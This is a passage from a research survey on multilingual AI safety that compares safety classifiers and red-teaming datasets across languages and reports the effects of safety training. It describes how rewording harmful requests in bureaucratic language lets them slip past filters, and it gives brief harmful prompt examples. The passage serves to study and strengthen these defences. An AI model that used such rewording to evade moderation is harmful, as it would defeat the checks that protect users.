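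Perspective was 72% accurate, but a filter that called every answer safe would have been about 80% accurate, because 2,392 of the 3,000 answers were safe. Perspective was built to recognise abusive comments, not advice on fraud or self-harm.

Kumar and colleagues trained the PolyGuard language models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three-quarters were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. The models classify the request and the answer as harmful or not, label the type of harm in each, and detect whether the chatbot refused.

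They compared it with older tools on three test sets: RTP-LX, which contains toxic prompts, and two sets created in October 2023, one by Wang and colleagues and the other by Deng and colleagues. The table gives the F1 score for the unsafe category, first in English and then in the other languages.

| Filter | RTP-LX | Wang and colleagues' set | Deng and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.97 / 0.82 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
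| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.88 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| PolyGuard, larger Qwen version | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.94 / 0.86 |

Perspective was the best of these filters at finding toxic prompts in English, and nearly as good as PolyGuard in other languages. On Wang and colleagues' requests, it was nearly useless outside English. It scored only 0.28 on the same requests in English, so the type of harm contributes to this failure as well as the language.

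PolyGuard did better, but its score also halved outside English on Wang and colleagues' set. Some of the errors may come from that set's multiple-choice questions, which are hard to label as safe or unsafe. Safety labels are uncertain in general. When Kumar and colleagues had annotators check samples of their own data, agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

PolyGuard still scores well in newer comparisons. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 filters on six existing multilingual datasets. The researchers' own filter, BabelGuard 7B, averaged an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for PolyGuard and 0.57 for OpenAI's current tool. On PolyGuard's own set of test requests, BabelGuard scored 0.91 and PolyGuard 0.89. *PGuard* (2026) ranked PolyGuard first on those requests, with 0.87, but another filter did better on chatbots' answers.

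High scores on existing tests can hide a dependence on obvious wording. Zhao and colleagues had language models write pairs of similar requests, one that broke a rule and one that didn't, much like HateCheck's contrasting cases. They then had the models rewrite both in bureaucratic or professional language, so that the harmful requests looked legitimate and the safe ones still mentioned dangerous subjects.

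| Filter | Simple requests: harmful caught / safe flagged | Rewritten requests: harmful caught / safe flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PolyGuard | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% |

PolyGuard missed nearly four in five harmful requests when they sounded official. But the comparison favours the last two filters, which received the relevant rule with each request, and BabelGuard had also been trained on data created in the same way. The rules come from 17 regulatory documents on AI, and many probably fall outside the categories that OpenAI's tool covers, so its near-zero results are weak evidence about its ability in other languages.

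Neither PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, nor *BabelSafe*, which covers 12, includes any language from Deng and colleagues' low-resource tier. The filters have improved mainly in languages where hate speech researchers also had the most data.

### Native speakers as writers and checkers

The native speakers who wrote Multilingual HateCheck had English cases to adapt. For Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, researchers at Cohere paid people to write harmful prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. These writers received a list of types of harm but no English sentences to adapt. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts.

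Despite the resemblance, Multilingual HateCheck may not have influenced the Cohere team. The main text of their paper doesn't cite it, and asking native speakers to write prompts is obvious enough that they could have thought of it independently.

The writers labelled each harm "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if recognising it depends on cultural or historical knowledge. A Spanish question about how many laundry detergent capsules it would take to kill a person who swallowed them is global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao should not go to school is local, because a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the education system has excluded. Local harms made up 49% of the Filipino prompts but only 19% of the Arabic ones.

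Hate speech researchers had found Hindi typed in Latin letters to be an important difficulty. The writers typed their Hindi prompts this way, but the team converted them to Devanagari script with Google's software before the experiments, so the results don't show how the model handles Hindi in Latin letters.

Aakanksha and colleagues used some of the prompts to create training data in six of the languages for an eight-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better. The table shows the share of the model's answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. The first row is calculated from the reductions they report.

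| Safety training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms worked best even for global ones, which suggests that culturally specific examples can teach a model something general about harm. Oddly, though, adding global examples to the local ones worsened results on both kinds of prompt. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to conclude only that what the model learned from either kind of harm carried over to the other.

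GPT-4 found only about half as much harm as native speakers did. In a sample of answers, native speakers rated 57% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 31%. After training on both kinds of harm, the figures fell to 31% and 14%, so training cut harmful answers roughly in half by either measure. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also recommends human oversight of automatic judges, especially for subtle harms, and gives precedence to human judgement when the two disagree.

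More recent projects often have a language model write the local prompts and native speakers check them. Neuwinger and colleagues had a model write a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, events and institutions, and then insert suitable ones into the templates. Human raters gave the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, so the method seems to produce believable text at a scale paid writers could not match.

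On average, adding local details to the requests did not make models more likely to give harmful answers. Seven of the eight models that Neuwinger and colleagues highlight gave fewer harmful answers to the localised requests than to the plain translations in their main test. The exception was Apertus 8B, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 10.1% to 12.2%. Localised requests did expose some failures that the translations missed, so they are a useful addition to translated tests.

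Deng and colleagues' requests, which native speakers translated in 2023, are also still in use. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes a repeat of the test with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the unsafe rates in high- and low-resource languages differed by no more than one percentage point. This is good evidence that these companies have largely closed the gap for plain requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three low-resource languages tested. The test did not include Zulu or Hmong. Since the requests have been public for three years, developers may have trained their models on them or on similar ones.

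*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used the same dataset to test 61 configurations of commercial models, collecting 1.9 million answers. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, caused some of the largest differences between languages on individual requests.
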